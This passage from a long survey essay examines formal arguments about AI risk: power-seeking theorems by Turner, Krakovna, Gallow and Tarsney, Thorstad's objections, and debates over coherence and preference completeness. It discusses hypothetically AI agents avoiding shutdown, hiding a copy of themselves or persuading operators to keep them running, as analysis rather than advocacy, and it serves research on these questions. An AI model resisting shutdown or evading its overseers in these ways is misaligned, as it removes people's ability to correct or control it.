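The way states are divided up also affects how to read the Pac-Man example in "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power". If Pac-Man goes left, he runs into a ghost and dies. If he goes right, he can still reach thousands of outcomes, so most reward functions favor going right. But "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" treats each game-over screen as a separate state, because the screen shows the maze as it was when he died. Many of the outcomes on the right are therefore later deaths. The theorem shows that Pac-Man tends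 to avoid dying on the next move, which is much weaker than showing that he tends to stay alive.

### Environments the theorems leave out

In exchanges on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, one critic listed kinds of environment that the theorems don't cover. Most environments involving chance fail the conditions. In a version of Pac-Man where one ghost moves at random, no policy that survives can guarantee a particular final screen, but dying at once can, so the outcomes of survival contain no exact copy of the outcome of dying. The theorems can also fail where the agent can return to earlier states, and the critic argued that they don't apply at any point where the agent can take an action and then undo it. He complained that readers had to master about 20 definitions to find this out.

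He also gave an example in which the agent can be shut down and yet most reward functions favor giving up power. In it, a car is on a one-way street with three parking places, the last of them a scrapyard, and only its average reward over an unlimited future matters. If the car stays at the first place, it keeps all three options and has a power of 3/4. If it moves on, it has two options and a power of 2/3. But the first place has the highest reward in only a third of the possible orderings of the three rewards, so in the other two thirds the car should move on. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's thesis, uses an example with the same numbers to prove that most reward functions can favor the option with less power.

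Turner replied that the theorem requires the two actions to lead to separate sets of long-run outcomes. The one-way street doesn't meet this condition, because the car can reach the second and third places whether or not it waits. He agreed that the paper should have explained the condition more simply. He added that the car still ends up somewhere other than the scrapyard in most orderings, and that shutdown meets the condition automatically, because an agent can't do anything else after it is shut down. His reply answers the street example but not the random ghost example, where the outcomes are separate but no exact copy exists.

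They also disagreed about a robot in a room with a vase. Turner and colleagues suggested that optimal policies tend to avoid breaking the vase immediately, because breaking it reduces the robot's options. The critic pointed out that swapping "whole" and "broken" in the description of every state turns each reward function that protects the vase into one that favors breaking it, so neither kind outnumbers the other. Turner answered that his claim was about breaking the vase immediately, since a robot with a whole vase can still break it later. Both could be right, because the critic was counting final states while Turner was counting the courses of action still open.

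### From optimal policies to AI in general

Turner and colleagues write in their 2021 paper that their results apply only to optimal policies in finite Markov decision processes. They extrapolate from these results and conjecture that far-sighted optimal policies tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". None of the theorems is about resources or other agents, and they add that they don't yet understand formally if, when or why an agent that seeks power in their sense takes power away from others.

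Later summaries often omitted the conditions. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) says in its abstract that in fully observable environments, most reward functions have an optimal policy that seeks power. It mentions the required symmetries only near the end. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) introduces the earlier work as showing that most reward functions give reinforcement learning agents an incentive to seek power, though it immediately adds that a trained agent may not do so. In a talk, Joe Carlsmith cited "formal results" for the claim that any objective in a large class gives a system a strong reason to reach states with many more options.

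The forum critic thought the paper's title alone could make readers think it proved a central argument for AI risk. Turner answered that he had qualified his claims more carefully than most authors do, and that it is possible to hedge too much. His paper was careful, but a reader who knew the result only from a sentence in someone else's introduction would have seen few of its qualifications.

### Agents that are not optimal

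Turner later considered his focus on optimal policies a mistake. Trained systems are rarely optimal, and he argued in 2022 that they need not adopt the reward as their goal.

Turner and Tadepalli replace optimality with a weaker property they call retargetability. It applies to processes that turn a setting, such as a reward function or a number on a dial, into a choice. A process is retargetable from A to B if every setting that produces A can be rearranged into one that produces B. If there are n ways to do this, and no two ever give the same setting, then at least n times as many settings produce B as produce A.

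In a simplified Pac-Man with three possible endings, suppose death is worth 10, a cherry 5 and an apple 0. Swapping death's reward with the cherry's makes the cherry best, and swapping it with the apple's makes the apple best. Of the six ways to assign these rewards to the endings, two make death best and four make survival best.

The process doesn't have to be good at maximizing anything. For example, a program is retargetable if it chooses death when a dial numbered 1 to 6 points to 1 and survival otherwise, but not if it always chooses death. The result therefore covers agents with limited computing time, which the 2021 theorems did not cover.

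"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power" (2022) expects better training methods to be more retargetable. Its example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player collects items from the rooms of a temple. DQN, an early learning algorithm, never gets out of the first room, so no choice of rewards can train it to leave. An algorithm that explores further will stay for the key in the first room if the key is worth more than a sword in another room. If the two rewards are swapped, it learns to leave and get the sword. The paper argues that the agents of 2022 were safe because nobody could train them to carry out plans complex enough to require power, and that this protection will disappear as training improves.

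"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" argues that retargetability grows with capability, which is reasonable because a system that can do many different things is more useful. But its theorem still counts every parameter setting equally, and n, the minimum ratio of settings that lead to power-seeking to settings that don't, still depends on how many outcomes the modeller lists. Developers also don't choose settings at random. If they train a system on a narrow range of rewards, the proportion of all possible rewards that lead to power-seeking is weak evidence about whether that system will seek power.

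Krakovna and Kramar, of DeepMind, tried to take training into account. They considered every reward function for which the agent's behavior in training was optimal, and assumed the agent had learned one of these as its goal. For example, in the video game CoinRun, the agent gets a reward for reaching a coin. If the coin is always at the end of the level during training, "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fit the training equally well.

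They then place the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on, but can't return to any state it visited in training. Training doesn't constrain the rewards of these new states, so we can rearrange those rewards and still have goals that fit the training. Suppose one of these goals favors shutdown. If we swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can revisit, the agent can collect repeatedly what it could previously collect only once, so the new goal favors carrying on. If there are n suitable states, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals avoid shutdown. With nine such states, that is at least 90%.

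"Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents" (2023) lists its simplifying assumptions and calls for work that relaxes them. One is that rewards are never negative. An agent that expected a negative reward at every further step would have a reason to shut down immediately. Another is that the agent's goal is chosen at random from all the goals that fit its training. That assumption is hard to reconcile with the behavior of an agent trained on the game CoinRun. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level. It had learned to value a feature of the old levels and looked for the same feature in the new ones. A goal chosen at random would usually assign the new states rewards unrelated to that feature.

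### What random goals do and do not imply

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that a superintelligence's goals are random, and asks what it would then do. He assumes that every possible future is equally likely to satisfy his agent, Sia, and that how much Sia likes one future is independent of how much it likes the others.

Gallow separates two claims that Bostrom's definition of instrumental convergence combines. Even if having resources would help Sia achieve its goals, Sia may not try to get them, because trying has downsides and might fail. Gallow says, for example, that a billion dollars would probably help him achieve his ends, but he isn't trying to become a billionaire, because he would rather spend the time on other things.

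He proves that in a one-off choice between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more acts, it is more likely to choose an act that leaves less to chance. If rewards for different futures follow the same bell curve, the spread of an act's expected utility is proportional to √(Σp²), where the p's are the probabilities of its possible results. An act with only one possible result scores 1 on this measure, and a coin toss between two results scores √(0.25 + 0.25), or about 0.71. The average of two results is less likely to be extremely good than a single result, so the coin toss is less likely to have the highest expected utility. In one illustration with three acts, the chances of Sia choosing each are 38%, 33% and 29%.

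Gallow finds two other biases, one towards keeping the agent's present goals and one towards acts that allow more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or greater intelligence. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward and Jen Semler with a third author, challenges even the bias towards keeping goals by arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

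The bias towards having more choices later supports part of what Turner and his coauthors claimed. But plans that seek power also tend to be less predictable, so the bias towards leaving less to chance makes an agent less likely to choose them. In a forum discussion of his draft, Gallow said he had no idea which bias would be stronger in a particular decision.

Gallow concludes that these biases at best weakly support the view that superintelligence will probably lead to catastrophe. This reassuring result also depends on how the modeller divides up outcomes. If shutdown is certain to lead to one outcome, it scores 1 on the measure of predictability. If we split that outcome into five equally likely versions, the score falls to √(5 × 0.04), or about 0.45, and Sia becomes less likely to choose shutdown from a list of three or more acts. Real goals are unlikely to be random in Gallow's sense.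 An agent that wants paperclips values two futures equally if they contain the same number of paperclips, so its values for different futures are closely connected. Gallow assumed random goals to test an argument from ignorance about goals, and he thinks finding the real dangers will take careful empirical work.

### Power as a wider range of possibilities

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney finds more truth in instrumental convergence than Gallow does, while assuming less about the agent's goals. He requires only that swapping the utilities of two outcomes doesn't make a goal more or less likely, that no assignment of utilities is impossible, and that the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes. He also assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility, though he is skeptical of the coherence argument for expecting this.

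On his account, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries over outcomes. He gives four precise definitions of "wider".

| Position X gives more power than position Y if | An agent with random goals, choosing between X and Y, is |
|---|---|
| X offers every lottery that Y offers, and others too | more likely to choose X |
| X extends the range of lotteries in Y in every direction | almost certain to choose X |
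| X offers every lottery that Y offers, and others too, once we swap the labels of some outcomes | at least as likely to choose X |
| X extends the range of lotteries in Y in every direction, once we swap the labels of some outcomes | more likely to choose X |

The first two results don't rely on counting outcomes. If extra money makes an agent better at achieving anything it might want, then the agent would prefer more money under almost any goal, and would even accept a small risk of a bad outcome to get it. Tarsney thinks information works similarly, because an agent that learns something without giving anything up can still do whatever it would have done otherwise.

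He suggests that the first two results also cover survival, because a living agent could get the same outcomes as a dead one by doing nothing. He says this takes "a modicum of idealization". "Dead" and "alive but doing nothing" have to count as the same outcome. If the modeller lists them separately, an agent that survives can no longer get every outcome that a dead one can, and the first two results don't apply.

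Most real choices also involve trade-offs, where each option offers something the other lacks. Tarsney proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of options and still predict what an agent with random goals will do. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In position X, the agent can rule out one outcome, leaving a 1/3 chance of each of the others. In position Y, it can raise the chance of one outcome to 1/2, leaving a 1/6 chance of each of the others.

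An agent that is happy with any outcome except one prefers position X, which guarantees an acceptable outcome, while Y gives one with probability 5/6. An agent that wants just one outcome prefers Y, which gives it a 1/2 chance of that outcome instead of the 1/3 chance under X. To predict which position an AI will choose, we need to know something about its goals.

The theory is more informative about agents that could gain almost complete control. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An expected utility maximizer can't be in a better position than that, and nearly absolute power is nearly as good. If an AI had a real chance of gaining such power, most goals would give it reason to try, unless its prospects were already very good or the attempt would set those goals back badly. The theory predicts much less in a world with many powerful agents,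 where seeking power is risky and closes off other options.

Tarsney's results also leave out agents that dislike certain actions for their own sake. An AI with a strong enough aversion to seeking power might refuse power even when having it would serve the AI's other goals. He suggests that if we know nothing about an AI, an attraction to power is as likely as an aversion to it, so the weaker results may still hold. However, developers can try to train such an aversion into an AI, and if they succeed, the assumption that we know nothing about it no longer holds.

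### From avoiding shutdown to taking over

Tarsney notes that one agent's power need not come at another's expense. If friends are ordering pizza and each would go along with any topping another suggested, all of them have absolute power over the pizza. Conflict arises when agents want different things and refuse to give way.

Another of Thorstad's challenges, which he calls premise shifting, concerns the gap between gaining power and taking it from others. An argument that AI will cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment requires AI to pursue some goal so far that success would have that result. The theorems show at most that many goals favor keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Most people want money but would not rob a bank to get it, because they also care about other people and the law.

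A defender could reply that people shut AI systems down, so an AI that wants to avoid shutdown has a reason to stop them. Avoiding shutdown would also be dangerous in itself, because developers must be able to correct a system that goes wrong. This reply makes the theorems relevant to safety, but it doesn't establish how far an AI would go. It might hide a copy of itself or persuade its operators to leave it running. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems to states, which often seek power without destroying every rival, perhaps because states give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. They regard the exact force of instrumental convergence arguments as an open question.

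Thorstad's remaining objection is that a rearrangement of an agent's rewards matters only if the agent could easily have had those rewards. If an agent values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less, most rearrangements of these values would make it avoid shutdown, but the agent acts on the values it has. Similarly, Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping his values for the two outcomes on paper doesn't show that he came close to being a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he could do to her creates many more rearrangements that favor crime, but it doesn't make him any more likely to commit a crime.

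Krakovna and Kramar offer a partial answer, because they count only goals that fit the agent's training. Their answer is strongest when new situations are so unlike training that the agent could have ended up with almost any values for them, and weaker when the agent has learned general ideas, such as not harming people, that still apply. Thorstad's 2024 paper similarly objects that theorems of this kind assume almost nothing about the people who design AI, and show at most that designers need to use some judgment.

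As evidence that AI can learn such ideas, Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumors to speed up its research. It answered no, because its goal would be to save lives and end suffering. The model could therefore recognize what was wrong with the plan. But as Thorstad pointed out in 2024, understanding that something is wrong is different from being motivated to avoid it, and a model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what a more capable system would do.

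## 2023: whether advanced AI must be able to compare every pair of options

Tarsney's theorems about power concern agents that maximize expected utility, although he doubted the coherence argument for expecting AI to do so. In 2023 the dispute over that argument turned to completeness, the axiom that rules out preferential gaps. Bales's premise of exploitability implies that a trader can lead any agent with such a gap into a guaranteed loss. If the premise is false for completeness, an advanced AI could avoid every dominated strategy without acting as if it maximized expected utility.

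In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) argued that advanced AI need not be able to compare every pair of options. He also examined the theorems that earlier writers had cited.

### An egg and a wedding album

Thornley imagines someone who can have either a Fabergé egg or their long-lost wedding album and prefers neither to the other. If adding a dollar to the egg doesn't make them prefer it to the album, they have a preferential gap rather than being indifferent.

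An agent's choices can reveal that it has no preference between two options and isn't indifferent between them either, but only when several choices are considered together. Thornley makes this point against the argument that an agent's preferences must be complete because it has to choose something. On that argument, an agent prefers whichever option it always takes, and is indifferent if it sometimes takes one and sometimes the other. Thornley replies that mixed choices don't imply indifference. Someone may toss a coin between the egg and the album, and also between the album and the egg with a dollar, yet always take the egg with the dollar over the egg without it. This can't be indifference, because the album would have to be equal in value to both the egg and the egg plus a dollar.

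Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, found completeness reasonable and asked for a sensible example of a useful, highly intelligent system without it. Another reader suggested three. Ranking everything might take too many resources. The system might learn its values from people, who have gaps in their preferences. Or its developers might train it to do nothing in unfamiliar situations, so that it takes the default whatever the alternatives are. A sceptic replied that an advanced AI facing an important choice would put some effort into finding out which option is better. That effort would close gaps that come from haste or ignorance, but a person can know everything about the egg and the album and still be unable to rank them.

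### A money pump for completeness

Thornley credits the simplest money pump against gaps to the philosopher Ruth Chang, who suggested it in 1997. Suppose a woman owns the egg, and a dealer tells her in advance about two offers. She can swap the egg for the album, and if she does, she can then pay a dollar to swap back. She has no preference between the egg and the album, or between the album and the egg less a dollar, so she may accept both offers. If she does, she ends up with the egg she started with and one dollar less.

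The agent can take A at once or go on to a choice between B and a slightly worse version of A. If it goes on and picks the worse version, it has followed a dominated strategy.

The man with the mug, the pen and the scarf wanted every trade that ruined him, but the woman doesn't want either of hers. She could avoid the loss by keeping the egg at the first offer or the album at the second, and neither choice would go against her preferences. But accepting both trades wouldn't go against them either. If she decides each offer by tossing a coin, she loses a dollar one time in four, which would be a serious waste for a machine that made such choices all day.

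### Thornley's rule

To prevent the waste, Thornley proposes a rule against choosing anything worse than an option you have already turned down. Once the woman has given up the egg, she may not take the egg minus a dollar, so she keeps the album.

An agent that follows the rule can't end up with something worse than an option it turned down. But the claim that the rule never makes the agent act against its preferences needs proof. Suppose an agent can take X, or go on to a choice between Y and Z.

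1. The agent knows what is coming and can predict its own choices. If Y and Z were both worse than X, it would take X.
2. So if it goes on, at least one of Y and Z is not worse than X.
3. Suppose Y is worse than X. The rule then tells the agent to take Z. This goes against its preferences only if Z is worse than Y.
4. But if Z is worse than Y, and Y is worse than X, then Z is worse than X. Both would be worse than X, which step 2 rules out.

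Thornley says the proof extends easily to problems with more outcomes. The proof assumes that the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows which trades it will face, and can reason backwards from later choices to earlier ones. He defends the last two assumptions by pointing out that a loss caused by ignorance or poor reasoning is not evidence of defective preferences.

This is a good defence against the charge that preference gaps are irrational, but it is weaker as an account of what a real AI will do, since the AI often won't know what offers are coming. One reader suggested that indifference would serve an agent better than a gap in that situation. Thornley replied that complete preferences don't protect an uninformed agent either. Suppose the woman gives up the egg because she expects to get it back with an extra dollar, then finds that she can only have it back for a fee of one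 dollar or two. She ends up worse off than she started, as would someone with complete preferences who made the same mistake.

The rule as first stated also failed in some cases involving chance. Suppose a man turns down $10 in favor of a lottery ticket with an even chance of winning $100, and the ticket loses. Someone then offers him $9 for nothing. Read literally, the rule requires him to refuse, because $9 is worse than the $10 he turned down. When a reader raised this kind of case, Thornley limited the rule to situations where the agent has not learned the outcome of an uncertain event since the earlier choice. Another reader pointed out that an agent following the rule has to remember what it has turned down, and that an agent with little memory might have better uses for it.

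### Must a rational agent ignore what it turned down?

Gustafsson has a stronger money pump in which an agent with a gap cannot avoid the loss. It depends on a principle he calls Decision-Tree Separability, which says that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach. When the woman chooses between the album and the egg less a dollar, the egg at its full value is out of reach. According to the principle, she can't be irrational to take the egg less a dollar. But making both swaps is irrational, so the first swap must be the irrational one. Gustafsson concludes that she must keep the egg whenever the alternative is a choice between the album and the egg less a dollar. He uses this requirement to build a series of offers that forces her to lose.

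Thornley replies that a forecast about AI must instead assume that advanced AI will in fact ignore options it has turned down. This assumption is doubtful, because remembering those options protects the AI from every money pump of this kind.

A reader also objected to the requirement itself. Suppose a person can't rank an apple against a banana. They can take a good banana now, or go on to a choice between an apple and a slightly worse banana. Under the requirement, they must take the good banana now, even if there is only a tiny chance that they would later pick the worse one. That tiny risk would break the tie if they were indifferent between the apple and the good banana, but there is no tie to break when they can't rank the two.

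Gustafsson argues that people can't escape money pumps simply by making a plan and sticking to it. Thornley agrees that someone with cyclic preferences would have to act against them to stick to such a plan. Once the man has swapped his mug for the pen and the pen for the scarf, he can avoid losing money only by keeping the scarf, even though he would rather pay to get the mug back. But the woman can stick to a plan without acting against her preferences, because she uses it only to choose between options she can't rank.

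Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for the other axioms assume completeness, so they don't work against an agent with incomplete preferences either. Thornley suspects that older, less careful versions also fail.

In the comments, a reader tested this suspicion on transitivity with a case like the one about the driver who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco and San Francisco to Palo Alto, but can't rank Berkeley against Palo Alto. Suppose the driver can start in either Berkeley or Palo Alto, and picks Palo Alto. They then pay a dollar to move to San Francisco and another to move to Berkeley, where they could have started for free. Thornley answered that a driver who foresees this will start in Berkeley.

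The reader then added a one-dollar charge for starting in Berkeley. The driver pays it, because being in Berkeley one dollar poorer is better than being there two dollars poorer. If there were no later trips, the driver would sometimes choose Palo Alto even when Berkeley was free, so the driver is in effect paying a dollar to avoid later offers. Thornley was inclined to call this irrational, though it isn't a dominated strategy.

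Thornley also conceded that the original money pump seems to work on a driver who doesn't know about the later trips. His rule would stop the loss only by making the driver refuse a move to San Francisco that they want. The proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes transitive preferences, which the driver lacks. Thornley had become less convinced that an AI would know its trades in advance, so he allowed that there may be some reason to expect advanced AI to have transitive preferences, but he maintained his claim about completeness.

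### Petersen's theorems

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Petersen proved more general results. An agent is "unexploitable" if its preferences never force it to accept a sure loss. It is "opportunistic" if it also never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain when its preferences allow but don't require it to. The woman who tosses coins over the egg and the album is unexploitable but not opportunistic.

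Petersen shows that even an agent that considers only the present offer is unexploitable, as long as outcomes are certain and no cycle in its preferences contains a strict preference. The condition on cycles is weaker than transitivity. To be opportunistic as well, the agent can follow a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. Under this rule, the agent compares whole plans and rules out any that it now considers worse than another. From the rest, it picks one that was not worse than an available alternative at an earlier point. This second step only chooses between plans that the agent finds acceptable, so the agent never acts against its preferences.

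The results also cover uncertain outcomes. For an agent that makes a new plan at every step, they require that the chance of an event not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. This condition fails if a dealer predicts the agent's plan and uses the prediction to decide whether to make an offer. The results don't require this condition for an agent that reasons backwards from the end of the problem.

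Petersen's theorems refute the premise that agents with incomplete preferences must be exploitable, because they describe agents that have gaps in their preferences and still avoid every sure loss. But the theorems also idealize, by assuming that the agent can check all its plans against one another, however many there are. No machine could do this in a problem as large as ordinary life. The theorems therefore show that gaps are compatible with competence, but not that training would produce a machine that follows Petersen's rule, even roughly.

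### Yudkowsky's reply

In a comment on Thornley's post, Yudkowsky offered an argument as a counterexample to its title. If an agent's preferences form a cycle, a trader can charge it a penny for each swap. If the agent can't compare two goods, the trader can swap them in whichever direction helps complete a cycle, and the agent will have no reason to object. Yudkowsky also cited the complete class theorem and concluded that at least one coherence theorem exists.

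Thornley replied that the penny trades rule out only cyclic preferences, and that an agent following his rule refuses some swaps. Yudkowsky's trader can exploit an agent that accepts any swap it has no preference about. But an agent can also refuse such a swap, and Thornley's rule specifies when it should.

Yudkowsky objected that one could just as well say a rock avoids dominated strategies, since it has no preferences to violate. He asked for a concrete example of something powerful that steers the future and whose behaviour is inconsistent but not wasteful, with a list of what it does in various situations. He added that an agent can follow a dominated strategy by passing up free money as well as by losing money. Thornley answered that a rock fits a utility function perfectly well, as something indifferent to everything. As an example, he described an agent's preferences but not its actions.

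In a later comment, Thornley described an agent that swaps A for B, swaps B back for A, and then refuses to swap A for an improved B. For example, it might trade the egg for the album and back again, then turn down the album with an extra dollar. If its preferences between these goods were complete, making both free swaps would mean that it valued the egg and the album equally, so it would accept the album with the dollar. But the agent ends up with the egg, which it doesn't consider worse than anything else it could have had.

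An agent with gaps in its preferences also doesn't have to turn down large gains. Another reader pointed out that someone who can't rank an apple against a banana can still be glad to trade the apple for a banana and $10,000.

These examples answer the logical part of Yudkowsky's challenge, but Thornley conceded more on whether a powerful machine would behave this way. Another reader thought anyone who tried to build the most powerful agent possible, without understanding it very well, would probably get something close to an expected utility maximizer. Thornley said this could well be right. He was mainly arguing against the view that an AI that starts out with gaps in its preferences will later lose them because of money pumps and theorems.

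### Two friends and a pizza

*Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) is the most developed defence of that view. Wentworth had argued in 2019 that an agent with gaps in its preferences can behave like a committee whose members each have a veto, without following a dominated strategy. Soares later persuaded him that this was wrong. Wentworth returned to the subject when Thornley entered a contest with a proposal to use such gaps to make AI accept being shut down. Thornley later developed the proposal in *The shutdown problem*.

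In their example, John and David share a pizza and trade it for another only if both prefer the new one. David gives mushroom 1 point, pepperoni 2 and anchovy 3. John gives anchovy 1, mushroom 2 and pepperoni 3. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either, so as a pair they have a gap between anchovy and each of the others. John vetoes any trade from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any trade from anchovy to pepperoni.

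John and David can do better by signing a contract in advance. Suppose they expect to share 90 pizzas. Thirty will be mushroom, which they can trade for anchovy, and 60 will be anchovy, which they can trade for pepperoni. If they veto every trade, David gets 30 × 1 + 60 × 3 = 210 points and John gets 30 × 2 + 60 × 1 = 120. If they give up both vetoes completely, they eat 30 anchovy pizzas and 60 pepperoni. David still gets 210 points, so he has no reason to sign a contract with those terms.

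But they can let chance decide whether David keeps his veto. If he gives it up with probability one half and John always gives up his, they can expect 60 anchovy pizzas and 30 pepperoni. David's expected score rises to 240 and John's to 150. The expected number of anchovy pizzas is the same as before, and pepperoni has replaced all the mushroom.

Wentworth and Lorell argue that whenever an agent prefers B to A and can't compare either with C, it can gain by committing itself to preferences that fill this gap. They conclude that such gaps are unstable. When none remain, a utility function can describe how the agent ranks its options. This falls short of expected utility because the function doesn't rank gambles between those options. When a reader asked about the independence axiom, Wentworth said he hadn't looked into it much.

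Wentworth and Lorell present the argument as an intuitive sketch and list several weaknesses. It assumes that the friends look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, and that they agree about which offers are likely. Readers added that a contract's drawbacks can outweigh its benefits, and that some choices are irreversible. Wentworth agreed that the argument weakens when a trade has no chance of happening. The agent is then indifferent between filling the gap in its preferences and leaving it, so it has no incentive to change.

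### Does looking ahead remove the incentive?

In the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley replied that the loss comes from the veto, and that an agent with gaps in its preferences can decide in other ways. He proposed the Caprice Rule, under which the agent rejects any sequence of trades if another available sequence would score at least as well on all its utility functions and better on at least one. The agent chooses freely among the rest. If John and David know that they can trade mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, the rule stops them from keeping the mushroom, so they don't need a contract.

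He then posed a dilemma. If an agent foresees the later trade, the Caprice Rule protects it. If it doesn't foresee the trade, it loses out in the same sense as someone who fails to buy a winning lottery ticket. It never finds out what it missed, so the loss gives it no reason to change its preferences.

Wentworth answered that real agents fall between these cases because they can think ahead without knowing which offers they will get. He added that small problems with a known list of trades are a poor model of the world. Thornley extended the rule to cover uncertain offers. For example, an agent with mushroom might be offered anchovy in exchange, with an even chance of a later offer to swap the anchovy for pepperoni. If it would accept the later offer, it can treat the first trade as a gamble with an even chance of anchovy or pepperoni. It may or may not prefer this gamble to keeping mushroom,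 but neither choice is dominated.

He also questioned how much a commitment would help an agent that can't look ahead. Suppose it must choose between A and B. In some cases, picking B would make an improved A available, and in the others, picking A would make an improved B available. If the two cases are equally likely, the agent makes a dominated choice half the time whatever it commits to. If the first case is 60% likely, committing to B reduces the rate to 40%. Foresight and the Caprice Rule reduce it to zero.

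In the example of the 90 pizzas, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. If John and David apply the Caprice Rule once, at the start, to plans for all 90, they reject the plan of vetoing everything, because the contract gives both of them more. They then choose the contract or some other plan that isn't dominated. Wentworth and Lorell are right that the veto wastes points. Thornley is also right that the friends can avoid the waste without changing what either of them likes, since they only need to choose a plan at the start.

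But Wentworth and Lorell suggest that the agent may not have to look ahead itself, since a designer, evolution or a training process could select its preferences. Thornley accepted that training might make gaps in preferences hard to keep, but he was still working out whether it would. He also pointed out that this differs from the traditional argument, in which the AI notices its own losses and changes its own preferences. If people choose the AI's preferences, they can leave gaps in them.

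### Gaps that fill in over time

A rule that depends on past choices might make an agent behave as if its preferences were complete. In the comments on Thornley's post, Charlie Steiner argued that such an agent still has gaps in its preferences internally, but appears from the outside to have settled them in the order it met them, so after enough choices it will look like an agent that can rank everything. Another commenter, Lucius, added that decision theory is only about behaviour, so the agent's internal workings make no difference.

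Thornley replied that the coherence argument can't rely on behaviour alone. As in Shah's example of the apple, banana and carrot, we can't tell whether an agent that trades in a circle is wasting money unless we know what it cares about. Once we specify what it cares about, we can see the gaps in its preferences from its behaviour.

Thornley accepted that the rule slowly fills some gaps in the woman's preferences. Suppose she turns down the egg and takes the album. From then on she must refuse the egg less a dollar, as if she preferred the album to it. But she can still choose either way between the album and the egg, or between the album and the egg plus a dollar. Thornley granted that a wide enough variety of choices would eventually make her act as if her preferences were complete, but he thought this might take a very long time or never happen.

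Petersen tried to calculate how far the process can go when an agent faces choices it had not thought possible. The rule fills no gaps in the agent's preferences if these choices involve no new options, and some gaps always remain even if they do. For example, suppose an agent can rank any two eggs and any two albums, but no egg against any album. However many unexpected choices it faces, it remains free to choose either the best egg or the best album.

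This guarantee doesn't cover chance events, and it has a more restrictive condition. If the agent can compare X with Y and Y with Z, it must also be able to compare X with Z. Many ordinary gaps don't satisfy this. Most people who can't choose between the egg and the album would take the egg if it came with a million dollars. They can compare the egg plus a million dollars with both the egg alone and the album, but not the egg alone with the album. Petersen's guarantee covers only gaps that remain whatever bonus is added to either option, and the woman's gap is probably not one of them.

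Petersen's argument about choices the agent can foresee is conceptual. A mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water might pick a direction arbitrarily. Once it is walking towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't show that it preferred hay, because the water was also acceptable when it set off.

Wentworth replied that this only moves the problem to the beginning, when the agent picks a plan. Afterwards, the agent behaves as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. He argued that safety depends on how the agent actually behaves, not on which other plans it might have chosen.

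The pizza contract supports him to some extent. If David's points count twice as much as John's, mushroom scores 4, while pepperoni and anchovy both score 7. The contract gets the highest possible total on this scale, so an observer could describe the pair as maximizing a single utility function. But as with Robert's hospital budgets, the observer has to find the function after seeing the plan. John and David could have chosen another undominated plan, such as one in which John never gives up his veto and David always gives up his, and that plan would fit only a different weighting.

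Wentworth's objection is therefore strongest against an agent that chooses one plan for its whole life. Such an agent would act like a maximizer from its first step, though nobody could tell in advance which function it would seem to maximize. An agent that plans only part of its future, as Savage thought all real people do, can still have gaps in its preferences when it reaches a choice it hasn't planned for.

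### How much a summary of a theorem has to say

Thornley and Shah disagreed partly about what counts as an assumption. Thornley had written that people can prove theorems without substantive assumptions, whereas money-pump arguments need them. Shah objected that every theorem has the form "suppose X, then Y", and that X is an assumption. Thornley answered that "if James is a bachelor, James is unmarried" is true whether or not James is married. Likewise, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is true even if no agent has ever satisfied its axioms. He was right about the logic, which also explains why the "if" matters, since dropping it turns a statement that is always true into a claim about real machines that may be false.

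A theorem's conditions are easy to omit when it is put into English, and Shah's own small theorem assumes completeness only through its definition of the agent. He would have been more sympathetic to a post that just advised researchers to mention completeness, though he thought it more important to argue for the assumption that an AI has goals. Thornley replied that a few extra words would have been enough, since writers could have said that agents with complete and transitive preferences must maximize expected utility or risk following a dominated strategy.

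Habryka objected to the title of Thornley's post, writing that by the same reasoning one could say there are no voting impossibility theorems. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved the best known of these, that no method of combining voters' rankings can satisfy a short list of fairness conditions. Arrow's theorem exists even though its assumptions don't always hold. A reader replied that the comparison supports Thornley's position. If someone used the theorem to predict that every future election will be badly flawed, it would be important to know that it doesn't cover approval voting, in which people mark all the candidates they find acceptable instead of ranking them.

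Shah said he had made the same point in 2018. Thornley thought the earlier post was good, but said he had not seen anyone point out that the claim about dominated strategies was false. Their criticisms overlap but apply to different kinds of machine. Shah's example is a robot that twitches on the floor and may have no goals. Thornley's agent can have strong goals, plan far ahead and refuse every bad trade while still being unable to rank some pairs of options, such as an egg and an album.

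## 2023 to 2025: continuity and the price of consistency

Thornley rejected the coherence argument because of completeness. In the same year, Bales rejected it because of continuity, the axiom that makes a small enough chance of any disaster worth taking for a gain. He thinks all three premises in his reconstruction of the argument (exploitability, avoidance and informativeness) are false. He rejects informativeness for Shah's reason, that any behavior fits some utility function. He suspects that the money pump for completeness works for modelling AI, so his objection to exploitability targets continuity instead.

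### Paying a penny to avoid any risk

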